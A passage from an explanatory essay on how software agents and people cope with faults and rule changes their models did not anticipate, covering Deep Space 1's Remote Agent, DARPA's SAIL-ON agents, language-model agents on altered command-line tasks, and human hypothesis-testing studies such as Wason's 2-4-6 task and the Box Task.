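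The first day brought one surprise that nobody had arranged. While the planner was making its first plan, a graph on the ground showed it abandoning partial plans and trying again far more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before. The team believed that conditions on the ground and in space were practically identical, and for a while nobody could explain the difference. The planner still finished with a correct plan. The file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft turned out to differ from the one on the ground computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Its model covered the new targets as well as the old ones, so it could handle them with ordinary planning.

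### The engine that did not stop

At about 7 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 18 May, roughly 20 hours into the run, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the software seemed healthy except that it had stopped carrying out its plan.

Livingstone had nothing to diagnose, because it compares sensor readings with the commands that the executive has sent. The executive had not sent a shutdown command, so the model predicted that the engine would keep thrusting. The continued thrust was a surprise only to the people on the ground, who were comparing the engine's behavior with the schedule.

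The team narrowed down the problem by elimination, using the short messages that Remote Agent sent back for each significant event, including those that passed between its parts. They could tell at once that the program was still running, that it hadn't deliberately abandoned the plan, and that more than a single command was missing. The executive could still handle simple commands from the ground, so the team used it to collect more information and then ended the run. Energy Daily reports that the run lasted 29 hours in total.

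By late that afternoon they had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Two of them could interfere with each other because a programmer had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that only one thread may enter at a time. The threads usually happened to run in a harmless order, but this time they ran in the other order and deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This had not happened once in thousands of opportunities during tests on the ground.

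*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from JPL, which ran the mission, quotes the planner's designer, Nicola Muscettola, saying that Remote Agent had provided "a list of possible reasons for the bug". That gives the software too much credit. In Bernard and colleagues' technical account, Remote Agent supplied the record of events, and people worked out from it what had gone wrong.

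The team quickly wrote a correction and, in about ten hours overnight, designed and tested a new six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives. On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the run but refused to send the correction, because it had not been tested enough and might contain an unknown bug. They preferred to keep the known bug, which seemed very unlikely to recur in six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case the deadlock did recur. On Friday Remote Agent flew again with the bug still in it, and the deadlock did not return.

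During Friday's run, a sensor message about the ion engine was lost between the spacecraft's main software and Remote Agent, and from then on Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error happened to be harmless. The team determined that the message had either never been sent or never arrived, but they did not find out why. People could consider faults that weren't on the software's list, but this time they only located the problem, so their result was much like a diagnosis of "unknown".

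### Would a richer model have helped?

An obvious reply is that the designers simply left something out. Livingstone's models could describe software as well as hardware, and already included the attitude control software. The designers could have added the executive as another component, with the modes "running" and "hung" and a restart as the repair. Livingstone would not have needed a model of threads, just as it didn't need a model of why a switch had stuck.

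The reply has a lot in its favour on recovery. The plan already specified when the engine should stop, and one of the team's displays on the ground marked overdue tasks. A similar check on board could have raised an alarm. It would have had to run outside the executive, since the executive was the part that carried out repairs. It would also have had to check for progress, not just signs of life, because the executive could still respond to the ground.

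The lost message supports the reply even more strongly, because the team knew beforehand that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and that periodically resending sensor values would have solved the problem. They had decided this was outside the scope of the experiment.

But a restart would have left the bug in place, and nobody would have known why the executive had stopped. A designer who knew enough to list the actual cause, a missing critical section, would have added the section instead. Listing a fault in advance makes sense for valves, because engineers can't prevent every valve from sticking but can prepare a repair. Most software bugs that survive until launch are ones nobody has thought of, and a general entry such as "executive hung" can cover their symptoms without explaining them.

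Larger models also bring new errors. Bernard and colleagues found that parts of a model built on different unstated assumptions could interact in unexpected ways. The planner's tests had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day run. The team couldn't test them all, so they picked 88 cases by hand and found two more bugs. In the last months, they sometimes left a known flaw in the model and avoided the situations that would expose it, because each change required another round of tests.

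The team's testing had a related gap. The team had concentrated its formal tests on the models of the spacecraft and expected those tests to exercise the underlying code too. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the code needed to be checked directly, with mathematical proof where possible. Engineers can prove that no ordering of the threads can cause a deadlock without first guessing a bad ordering, though someone still has to think of checking for deadlock.

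Software can also extend the list of faults itself. *Detection of Unanticipated Faults for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Online Topic Models* (2018) describes a method that learns patterns of behaviour from a vehicle's earlier dives without human labelling, and can add new patterns to fit the data. This is closer to model revision than anything on Deep Space 1. But the method doesn't identify the cause of a new pattern or suggest a repair, so an engineer still has to work out what the pattern means.

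Diagnosing faults that are missing from the model is still a research problem. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) notes that several existing methods work well when the true fault is in the model, but that their guarantees are unclear when it isn't. The paper's definition of when a fault can be diagnosed allows for faults outside the model. Researchers still use the approach behind Livingstone. *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, by Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, combines models of the physics with probabilities to infer the state of a simplified rover's power supply. Brian Williams, who helped design Livingstone, is a co-author.

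## A research programme that changed the rules without warning

Remote Agent's designers had set their own test. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme that would give the two jobs to different researchers. One group built software agents for games and simulations. Another changed the rules partway through, without warning, and scored how well the agents coped.

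The programme was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). A novelty is a change in the world that breaks an assumption built into the system. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme's manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of a chess game in which the board grows or the rooks start moving like bishops. An agent would have to recognise that the world had changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and then update its model. Researchers usually shorten this to three steps: detect, characterise and accommodate.

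### Hidden changes and how to score them

Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how the programme worked until it ended in 2023. Ten teams designed agents and six teams evaluated them, with a "firewall" between the two. The evaluators did not tell the designers what the changes would be or how they generated them. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle eight classes of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the classes with chess:

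- **Single entities.** The board gains columns (objects), the opponent adopts a new opening (agents), or the opponent takes longer over each move (actions).
- **Several entities.** Rooks and bishops swap starting squares (relations), or capturing a piece costs the player one as well (interactions).
- **The game as a whole.** Every piece moves forward one square every three turns (environment), a player wins by capturing one piece of each type (goals), or captured pieces return after a delay (events).

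A trial begins with ordinary games. The evaluators then introduce one change, at a point unknown to the agent, and leave it in place. A baseline agent, a strong conventional program that doesn't look for novelty, goes through the same trial.

The evaluators measure detection in three ways: how often the agent raises the alarm only after the change, how many games after the change it takes to do so, and how often it raises a false alarm beforehand. They need all three because an agent could avoid false alarms by waiting a long time, or avoid delay by raising the alarm at the slightest oddity.

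Two ratios measure recovery:

Reaction = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

Improvement = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

Suppose the baseline scores 80 per cent before the change and 48 per cent after it, while the agent scores 72 per cent after it. The reaction score is 72/80 = 0.9, and the improvement score is 72/120 = 0.6. An improvement score of 0.5 means the agent did no better than a program that ignored the change. The evaluators also calculate both scores for the first tenth of the games after the change, and the improvement score for the last tenth, to see whether the agent is still recovering.

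### A pole that falls too fast

HYDRA, one of the SAIL-ON agents, responds to a novelty by changing its model of the world. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) argues that Markov decision processes and replanning are not enough when the world itself changes, because both assume the model is correct. HYDRA's model is written in PDDL+, a planning language that can describe continuous processes such as a ball's flight. Each process has its own entry, so HYDRA can change its value for gravity without changing the rule for how a ball bounces.

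One of its test problems is a version of CartPole, in which a program pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. To plan its pushes, the program needs values for quantities such as gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) points out that a non-adaptive agent keeps these values fixed even when they no longer match the world.

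Suppose the evaluators double gravity from 10 to 20 metres per second squared. The numbers below are a simplified illustration, but the method follows *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023), which adapted HYDRA for a military simulator.

1. **Predict.** HYDRA makes a plan and records what its model expects to happen. At one point the pole is at rest, leaning by 1 degree, and the plan leaves the cart alone for 0.6 seconds. The model predicts leans of 1.3, 2.5 and 5.2 degrees after 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds.
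2. **Measure the mismatch.** The pole actually leans by 1.7, 4.5 and 13.4 degrees. HYDRA adds up the differences, C = Σ γⁱ × |observedᵢ − expectedᵢ|, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later differences less weight, because errors build up over time. With γ = 0.9, C is 8.0.
3. **Search.** If C is above a threshold set to allow for ordinary noise, HYDRA tries small changes to its model. It recalculates what the same plan should have produced under each altered model and compares that with what happened.
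4. **Keep the best change and replan.** HYDRA repeats the search until the mismatch falls below the threshold. It then makes its next plan with the repaired model.

Suppose the designers let HYDRA change gravity in steps of 5 and the pole's length in steps of half a metre.

| Model | Lean at 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed: gravity 10, pole 1 m | 1.3° | 2.5° | 5.2° | 8.0 |
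| Gravity 5 | 1.2° | 1.7° | 2.7° | 10.6 |
| Gravity 15 | 1.5° | 3.4° | 8.6° | 4.5 |
| Gravity 20 | 1.7° | 4.5° | 13.4° | 0 |
| Pole 1.5 m | 1.2° | 1.9° | 3.4° | 9.8 |
| Pole 0.5 m | 1.7° | 4.5° | 13.4° | 0 |

Two models fit perfectly, because halving the length of a free-falling pole speeds up its fall exactly as much as doubling gravity does. HYDRA would wrongly conclude that the pole had shrunk, because that model is one step away and the correct one is two. Data recorded while the cart is being pushed would correct the mistake. A push tips a short pole faster than a long one whatever the gravity, so only the model with gravity at 20 would fit both kinds of data. A real run includes many pushes, which helps, but this kind of search can only separate explanations that predict different observations.

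### Missions against a longer-range missile

In the 2023 military study, an F-35 had to strike a radar station defended by a missile launcher. HYDRA's model gave the missiles a range of 40 kilometres, but Chao and colleagues raised the real range to 90 kilometres from the second of 20 missions onward. A baseline agent that kept using the old range succeeded in 15 of the 19 changed missions, because the missiles sometimes missed, and lost the aircraft in the other four. Elsewhere, the paper gives the baseline's failure rate as 37 per cent. HYDRA succeeded 95 per cent of the time. After losing an aircraft, it increased the missile range in its model from two grid squares to four and planned a longer route around the launcher.

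The advantage amounts to about three missions. The test was also easy in that Chao and colleagues chose the change themselves and had allowed HYDRA to adjust only missile range.

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues presented a fuller version under the same title in 2024, covering six of the eight classes. The baseline was HYDRA with detection and repair switched off. In the more realistic of two simulators, the baseline never destroyed the target after any change. HYDRA destroyed it in 71 per cent of missions after severe weather appeared on the route, in 64 per cent after an enemy site became harder to destroy, and in only 9 per cent after the missile range increased. However, HYDRA's aircraft survived in 64 per cent of the missions with increased missile range, while the baseline's survived in none.

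HYDRA also raised false alarms in 22 per cent of cases in the missile-range tests and 17 per cent in the hardened-site tests. In both sets of tests, it destroyed fewer targets than the baseline before anything changed. Chao and colleagues say their model didn't yet cover all the simulator's ordinary variation.

The most revealing result comes from tests in the simpler simulator where enemy aircraft changed where they patrolled, or advanced new jets appeared. HYDRA had no adjustable quantity for enemy jets. It detected that its aircraft had been destroyed and the target had survived. A longer-range missile would have had the same effect, so HYDRA increased its estimate of the missile range by one square. Its next route kept further from the missiles and happened to avoid the jets as well. HYDRA had accommodated the novelty after characterising it wrongly. Like the robot that turns away from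 a painted door, it would appear to have understood, but jets that patrolled further out would catch its aircraft again.

### Two hundred days in a smart home

Another SAIL-ON agent, OTACON, handles novelty without identifying what has changed. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested it on using motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise which of eleven activities, such as cooking or sleeping, a resident was doing. Each trial simulated 200 days, based on records from four real homes, with the change introduced between days 30 and 50. They ran 90 trials for each class of novelty, and the evaluators told OTACON's developers what the changes were only after the tests.

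OTACON builds a probabilistic model of normal sensor readings and calculates the surprise of each new one, as in the door example. It then checks for a lasting shift in the level of surprise. If it finds one and accuracy has fallen, it estimates when the shift began and retrains its activity classifier on data collected since then.

| Change | Detected correctly | Average days to detection | Reaction | Improvement |
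|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensors come on | 17% | 103 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Resident's routine shifts | 94% | 14 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Another resident's data mixed in | 90% | 7 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Sensors in one room go off | 17% | 95 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Cold triggers motion sensors | 57% | 37 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Resident pretends to go out | 87% | 19 | 1.11 | 0.54 |
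| Activities speed up | 22% | 48 | 1.06 | 0.52 |

The delays are calculated only from trials in which OTACON detected the change correctly. It raised a false alarm in at most 11 per cent of trials for any class. A standard method that monitors the error rate for changes raised one in at least three-quarters of trials, even after tuning.

The two sensor changes were hard to detect largely because they did so little harm. The classifier kept working, so there was nothing to repair. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded from the whole programme that recovery does not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents coped with a change because their method didn't rely on what had changed. The improvement scores of 0.51 are also weak evidence of adaptation, because OTACON's developers had tuned their classifier more than the baseline's, and theirs was usually slightly better even before the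 change.

OTACON usually detected the visitors within about a day, and after adapting it was roughly one and a half times as accurate as the unadapted baseline. But it was still less accurate than the baseline had been before the visitors came. Holder and colleagues explain that the classifier doesn't model how people produce sensor readings, and that with visitors it has to identify who is moving as well as what they are doing. Retraining changed how it matched readings to the same eleven activities, but didn't add a hidden variable for a second person. The researchers would like a future version to propose such variables, which would be model revision.

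OTACON also had help from the evaluation system, which gave it the correct activity for up to half of its classifications once it had raised the alarm. These answers came from people who had labelled the original records. In a real home, someone would have to supply such answers after every alarm.

### People and altered Angry Birds

Few of these tests included human players. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared people with 11 programs on a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combined eight novelties, one from each SAIL-ON class, with five kinds of physical problem, such as making an object roll, fall or slide. Solutions to the ordinary levels would fail on the altered ones, and players could not avoid the effects of the change. The paper gives the example of a bowling alley whose floor becomes slippery, so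 the player has to learn to bowl on the new surface.

People did far better than any of the programs. Some programs that played the ordinary levels well did much worse after the change, and those that could adapt generally took longer than people. Gamage and colleagues made the changes easy to detect, since a player only had to notice that the old solution had stopped working. The programs therefore fell short of people mainly in working out what to do next.

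Part of the gap may come from what people already know. Someone who has ridden a bicycle on a wet road has some idea how things behave when friction drops, whereas a program may have encountered only the game's ordinary physics. *NovPhy* shows that people recover better than programs from physical surprises, but it doesn't establish how much of that advantage comes from forming new explanations and how much from already having suitable ones.

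### What HYDRA's designers left adjustable

HYDRA can only discover changes in quantities that its designers made adjustable. The 2024 study used five: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, whether something the aircraft must not hit lies near a target, the range of each enemy missile, and how much damage each enemy site can take. Chao and colleagues picked them by hand because a search over every quantity in the model would take too long. Even five quantities with ten settings each give 100,000 possible models.

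HYDRA does revise its model, since it alters a rule that its planner had treated as fixed. But this is close to choosing from a very long list of explanations that nobody wrote out. It is still an advance on Livingstone, whose designers had to name each fault or leave it as "unknown". HYDRA's designers only had to anticipate that gravity might vary, and the search could find the value.

Mohan and colleagues argue that the approach lets a program adapt quickly. A novelty often affects only a few parts of a model, so a program that can change those parts separately needs far fewer observations than one that retrains from scratch. People can also read the repair and judge whether it makes sense. The researchers accept that a world can change in infinitely many ways, and recommend modelling as many relevant features as the planner can handle. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting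 Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) claim only that HYDRA deals quickly with "a class of novelties".

Other agents could change more than preset values. Coltrane, as Holder and colleagues describe it, searches for the smallest changes to the program code that represents its world. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) describes an agent in a game like Minecraft that can no longer get rubber from ordinary trees and has to learn to use a new rubber tree. The agent could also learn to act on things and relationships missing from its knowledge. But it still needed suitable inputs. When a crafting table caught fire, the agent's input data already included whether the fire was on or off.

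The other limit is that researchers also designed the surprises. SAIL-ON used the firewall to address this, and there is evidence that it worked. OTACON's developers, for example, prepared their program for activities it had never seen, and none appeared in the smart-home tests. But that case also shows how narrow a generator can be, since the evaluators left out new activities for lack of real data. The agents' designers also knew the eight classes, because in the final phase their agents had to describe each change in those terms. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered" and that the secrecy makes results hard for outside reviewers to verify.

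### A changed command line

A language model doesn't need a preset list of adjustable quantities, because it can put any explanation it comes up with into words. Some researchers test this with unfamiliar games. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks at a computer's command line to test language-model agents, which are models that repeatedly call tools and read the results.

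Their system, AGNI, starts from a successful solution by the model GPT-5.5 and finds an assumption the solution relied on, such as that the agent can save files in a particular folder. AGNI then makes that assumption false. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails and another one works. The agent receives the original instructions, which don't mention the change.

On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84 per cent on the ordinary tasks to 53 per cent on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97 to 75. Scores on the ordinary tasks were a poor guide to how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini scored 95 per cent on the ordinary tasks and 62 on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89 and 74.

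When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, the models regained 72 per cent of the lost performance on average. Yet the agents had often noticed the change without being told. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read the records of each run and marked how far the agent had got:

| | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 79% | 78% |
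| Grok-4.20 | 80% | 55% | 47% |

The weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. This seems to conflict with another lesson from SAIL-ON, where Holder and colleagues found that characterising a novelty did little to help agents adapt to it. The two results may concern different kinds of knowledge, since knowing that a folder is read-only helps an agent choose an action, whereas knowing that a change belongs to the class "environment" doesn't.

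Training can improve adaptation, though practice on ordinary tasks alone did not close the gap. It raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36 to 57 per cent on ordinary tasks but only from 7 to 11 per cent on altered ones. When half the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, success on new altered tasks rose to 29 per cent. It reached 38 per cent when the model also learned to label each of its actions as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

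Singh and colleagues caution that using language models to build and judge the tests may have introduced biases. GPT-5.5 was one of the systems tested, but it also supplied the original solutions, designed the changes and judged the runs. AGNI therefore lacked the separation between test designer and test taker that SAIL-ON's firewall provided. AGNI also discarded any altered task that GPT-5.5 failed on every attempt, so the test left out the changes that GPT-5.5 was least able to handle.

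## How people find a hidden rule, and how language models do on the same tasks

The agents in AGNI's tests often noticed that something had changed but still failed to find a strategy that worked. Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty in people since 1960, when Peter Wason asked 29 participants to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The experimenter showed them 2-4-6 and said it fitted the rule. They could propose other triples, writing down a reason for each, and the experimenter told them only whether each one fitted. They had up to 45 minutes and could announce the rule whenever they felt sure.

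The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six people, about one in five, named it at their first attempt, although 21 found it in the end. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results before repeating the task with language models.

### Why the wrong rule survived

The sequence below is invented, but it shows how people go wrong.

| Triple | Rule the person has in mind | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
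|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Even numbers going up by two | Yes | Yes |
| 20-22-24 | Even numbers going up by two | Yes | Yes |
| *Announces this rule* | | | *Wrong* |
| 1-3-5 | Any numbers going up by two | Yes | Yes |
| *Announces this rule* | | | *Wrong* |
| 5-10-15 | Numbers with equal gaps | Yes | Yes |
| 3-8-20 | Numbers with equal gaps | No | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | Any increasing numbers | No | No |
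| *Announces this rule* | | | *Right* |

Every triple with equal upward gaps is also increasing, so the experimenter had to say yes to 5-10-15. Only a triple outside the person's rule, such as 3-8-20, could show that the rule was too narrow.

Suppose the person gives a probability of 0.5 to even numbers going up by two, 0.3 to any numbers going up by two and 0.2 to any increasing numbers. All three rules predict a yes for 8-10-12, so a yes is no surprise and doesn't change the probabilities. A yes for 3-8-20 has a probability of only 0.2, and it rules out every rule except the correct one, any increasing numbers. If the person hadn't considered that rule, the yes would have had a probability of zero, and they would have to think of a new rule.

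The people whose first announcement was right had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current rule for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

The experimenter also told people when the rule they proposed was wrong. For anyone who had tried only triples that fitted, this was the first sign of a mistake. Of the 23 people who didn't get the rule at the first attempt, 15 found it later. Without being told, many would presumably have left believing a wrong answer.

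### When looking for a yes makes sense

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias, and many saw it as irrational. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that testing cases you expect to fit, which they called positive testing, is not the same as protecting a belief. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out their argument in terms of how the guess relates to the true rule. Positive tests can never refute a guess that is narrower than the rule, as in Wason's task, but only positive tests can refute one that is broader. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below ten", the experimenter would have said no to the triple 8-10-12.

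Positive testing is also a good default when the thing you are looking for is rare. Suppose 50 parts in a batch of 1,000 are defective. An inspector suspects the 50 parts from one supplier, but only 25 of those are defective, and the other 25 defective parts are elsewhere in the batch. If she checks one of the suspect parts, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding a counterexample. If she checks one of the other 950, the chance is under 3 per cent. Wason's rule, by contrast, allowed a huge number of triples, and his starting example suggested a much narrower rule. His experiment shows that people rely on positive tests where these don't work, but it doesn't show that they were trying to avoid bad news.

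Language models have the same habit. Jhaveri and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old, on 80 games with hidden rules about three integers. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for a small model, Qwen3-8B, answering without extended reasoning, to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The higher figure isn't comparable with the 72 per cent of Wason's participants who eventually found his rule, because the models faced different rules and stated a guess on every one of up to 45 turns, and a single correct guess counted as success.

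The more useful part of the study tested changes to the prompt. Under one instruction, first developed for people, the model had to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite. Under another, it had to find two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for all the rest, called MED, so that a triple that didn't fit the first rule became an example of the second. For the six models that reasoned at length before answering, average success rose from 42 to 55 per cent with opposites and to 57 per cent with paired rules. The five models that answered directly gained a little from opposites, but paired rules reduced their average from 19 to 13 per cent.

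Seeking counterexamples is only part of the explanation, though. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent even though it proposed a smaller share of triples that could contradict its guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* replaces numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. A player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", all vertebrates, when the rule is "animals". Bertolazzi and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 such games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best. It solved 75 per cent of the games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were positive. Among the models without extended reasoning, 66 to 82 per cent of tests were positive, and the best model solved 41 per cent of the games. No people played, so the results only compare the models with each other.

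### A toy with an unexplained key

Wason's participants had to loosen a rule, whereas people doing a task that David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar described in 1988 usually had to switch to a different kind of rule. Klahr and Dunbar gave 20 university students a programmable toy tank called BigTrak and taught them the keys for moving, turning and firing. They then asked the students to think aloud while working out what a key marked RPT did.

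The key takes a number. Most people's first idea was that the number counts repetitions, so that RPT 2 repeats something twice. Suppose a student enters "forward, left, fire, RPT 2". BigTrak carries out the three steps and then does something more, which depends on the rule:

| Possible rule for RPT N | Extra movements after "forward, left, fire" with N = 2 |
|---|---|
| Run the whole program N times in all | Forward, left, fire |
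| Repeat the last step N times | Fire, fire |
| Repeat the last N steps once | Left, fire |

BigTrak turns left and fires, because RPT N repeats the last N steps once. A student who guesses first that RPT N repeats the whole program N times, and then that it repeats the last step N times, has changed a detail but still assumes that the number is a counter. To find the right rule, the student has to see that the number selects which part of the program to repeat. Klahr and Dunbar called each of these ways of understanding the key a "frame".

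Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule within the 45 minutes allowed, taking about 20 minutes on average. Klahr and Dunbar explained the process as two linked searches, one through possible rules and the other through possible experiments. Students used a possible rule to decide which programs were worth entering, and used the results to come up with new rules.

A poor choice in the second search can stall the first. With RPT 1, "repeat the last step N times" and "repeat the last N steps once" predict the same movement, so a student can't learn which is right no matter how many such programs they enter. They can tell the rules apart by using programs of several steps, with N between one and the program's length.

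Klahr and Dunbar found that students differed in how they reached the new frame. Seven students, labelled Theorists, thought of the selector rule before they had seen clear evidence for it, and then tested it. The other 13, labelled Experimenters, gave up on their rules for a while, entered programs just to see what would happen, and worked out the selector rule from the results. The Theorists ran about half as many experiments as the Experimenters.

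In a follow-up, Klahr and Dunbar asked ten people to list possible rules before touching the toy. Several named the correct one, and the group needed far fewer experiments. Those people could already think of the rule and only needed a reason to look for it. The same request would not help an artificial agent whose designers have fixed its list of rules.

### Seven ways to treat an awkward result

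The students also often kept rules that an experiment had just contradicted. In 1993 Clark Chinn and William Brewer drew on psychology and the history of science to list seven ways people respond to data that conflict with their theory. People give up the theory only in the last of these. The examples here imagine a student who believes that RPT 2 runs the whole program twice and has just watched BigTrak turn left and fire.

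| Response | What the student might think |
|---|---|
| Ignore the result | Nothing; the student enters the next program |
| Reject it | "I must have pressed the wrong key." |
| Exclude it from the theory's scope | "That's about the wheels, not the repeat key." |
| Hold it in abeyance | "I can't explain that yet, but I will." |
| Reinterpret it | "It did go forward again, only too little to see." |
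| Change the theory at the edges | "The second run skips the first step." |
| Change the theory | "The number picks out the steps to repeat." |

The change at the edges is the easiest to miss because it fits everything seen so far. A five-step program with RPT 2 would reveal it.

Each of these responses can be reasonable. People do press wrong keys, and a scientist who dropped a theory at every odd reading would never keep one. The trouble comes when someone explains away each result separately, with an excuse that is plausible by itself.

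At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let out excess pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping from the reactor. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the control system was no longer signalling the valve to open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. A gauge on a connected tank showed the water level rising, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, as it would be if steam were escaping, but the valve had leaked slightly for some time and they attributed the heat to that leak.

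They believed this explanation for more than two hours. Then Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived, suspected the valve, and the crew closed a second valve behind it. This stopped the leak, but they still did not realise how little water covered the core, and much of the damage happened afterwards.

These operators knew that a valve could stick. In the terms used for the robot's door, the right explanation was on their list, but they had given it almost no weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability of a stuck valve is 5 per cent, and that the hot pipe is ten times as likely if the valve is stuck as if it is leaking. An operator who thinks the light is a hundred times less likely to go out with the valve open than with it shut would put the probability of a stuck valve at about half a per cent. An operator who knows that the light shows the command sent to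 the valve, not the valve's actual position, would put it at about 34 per cent and send someone to check.

Mehler had no better instruments than the night crew, but he saw the readings all at once and had not already explained each one. That may be the main advantage of having someone new check.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

People hold on to one explanation instead of weighing several partly because there are soon too many possibilities to update the probability of each in their heads. If loops are excluded, three components can form 25 different networks of cause and effect, four can form 543, and five can form 29,281.

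The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others. *Formalizing Neurath's ship* (2017), by Neil Bramley, Peter Dayan and colleagues, turns the image into an algorithm. The learner keeps a single network in mind. When new evidence arrives, the learner picks one pair of components, leaves all the other links alone, and reconsiders only whether and in which direction that pair is linked:

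P(link | other links, recent evidence) ∝ P(recent evidence | link, other links) × P(link)

The learner draws a new link at random according to these probabilities, perhaps repeats this for another pair or two, and stops. The learner keeps only the resulting network and forgets how probable the alternatives were.

For example, a machine has three lights, and A switches on both B and C, but someone believes that A switches on B and B switches on C. When they hold B off and switch on A, C lights up. Their network doesn't allow this, so they add a link from A to C. Later they switch on B by itself and C stays dark, so they remove the link from B to C. They have reached the correct network with two small changes, without considering the other 22 possible networks.

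Bramley and colleagues found support for this account in three experiments in which people worked out such networks by intervening on them. The account explains why a new theory resembles the old one, since most of its parts are the same.

It also suggests why BigTrak was hard. A student who believes that RPT N means "repeat the last step N times" can change what is repeated or how often. For "forward, left, fire, RPT 2", changing what is repeated gives "repeat the last N steps N times", which predicts left, fire, left, fire. Changing how often gives "repeat the last step once", which predicts a single shot. BigTrak turns left and fires, so the student has to make both changes to predict correctly. A learner who changes one part of the rule at a time has to pass through a rule that the evidence already contradicts. The random draw sometimes allows this, but a person may well decide that the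 whole idea is hopeless and go back.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models people as holding a small pool of rival rules, whereas in other accounts people carry only one hypothesis. Each rule has a short description in words and a version in computer code that makes exact predictions. The model gives shorter descriptions a higher prior probability.

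Age also seems to affect how people search for a rule. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (Bramley and Xu, 2023), 54 children aged about nine and 50 adults tried to find hidden causal rules by running their own tests. The children ran more elaborate tests and proposed much more complex rules than the adults, but settled on the correct ones less reliably.

### Five boxes and a misleading teacher

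Both children and language models have been given the Box Task. In the original study, 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. A teacher on video first misled them by telling them to use the key that matched the box's colour, and opened the red box with the red key. In fact, each box opened with the key whose number equalled the number of shapes on the box. The demonstration fitted both rules because the red box had one moon and the red key had the number 1. Some shapes were visible only if a child picked the box up.

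Sixty-six children opened all five boxes. Afterwards the experimenters showed each child pictures of new boxes and asked which key would open them. Only 15 consistently chose by number, while 30 chose by colour, 28 by shape, and nearly all the others followed no clear rule. So most of the children who opened every box did so without discovering how the boxes worked.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, built a model of what the children did. The model could generate new rules during the task. It also treated the evidence as unreliable, because the locks were stiff and children often tried the same key in the same box twice running. If a rule says that a key should open a box, the model assigns success a probability of ρ. When ρ is 1, a single failure multiplies the rule's weight by zero and removes it for good, but when ρ is 0.7, a failure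 multiplies the weight by 0.3 and the rule can recover. Versions of the model without either feature fitted the children's behaviour far worse.

Qin and colleagues then had language models propose the rules. A harness, meaning the program around the model, kept a small set of candidate rules written as Python functions. It used ordinary probability to weight them by how well they fitted the results and to choose the most informative key to try next. It also picked the rule that fitted worst and asked the language model to rewrite it.

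One run with GPT-5.2, in a version with hidden shapes and keys that sometimes jammed, began like this:

| Step | Rule | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same colour | White key, white box | Stays shut |
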